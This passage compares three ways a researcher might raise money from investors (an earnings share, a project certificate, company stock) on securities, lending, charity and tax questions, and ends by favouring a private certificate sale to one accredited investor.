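| | Share of all earnings | Project certificate | Company stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a security? | Probably, with fifty buyers | Probably, though less clearly for finished work | Yes |
| Is it a consumer loan? | Often, and clearly in California | Less likely | No |
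| What could stop investors from collecting? | Limits on wage assignments, and bankruptcy | Prize rules, or an employer's rights | The company may not own the reward, or may decide not to pay it out |
| Can a charity pay? | It can pay the researcher for their work | Yes, but profits for investors are hard to justify | It can buy research or award a prize, but buying out investors raises the same difficulty |
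| When does the researcher owe tax on the money raised? | Unclear | Possibly at once | Not when the company sells new shares, but salary is taxable |

A share of all earnings has the most legal problems, even though it gives investors the steadiest income. A certificate avoids many of the rules on wages and lending, but its tax treatment and its value to a charity are still uncertain. Company stock is easier to handle because it is certainly a security, and lawyers have standard documents for selling it. But the $5,000 assumed earlier for setting up and running a company would use half of the researcher's $10,000.

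Because so little money is at stake, the researcher would do better to sell a certificate privately to one accredited investor they already know. They could ask a particular foundation to agree in writing to the sale and to pay the investor's share directly. This would avoid the ban on advertising and most of the uncertainty about prize rules, and courts that require pooling of investors' money might not treat the contract as a security. But the researcher would lose access to the fifty strangers the website was supposed to reach, and a researcher who knows a rich person interested in AI safety could ask that person for a grant instead.
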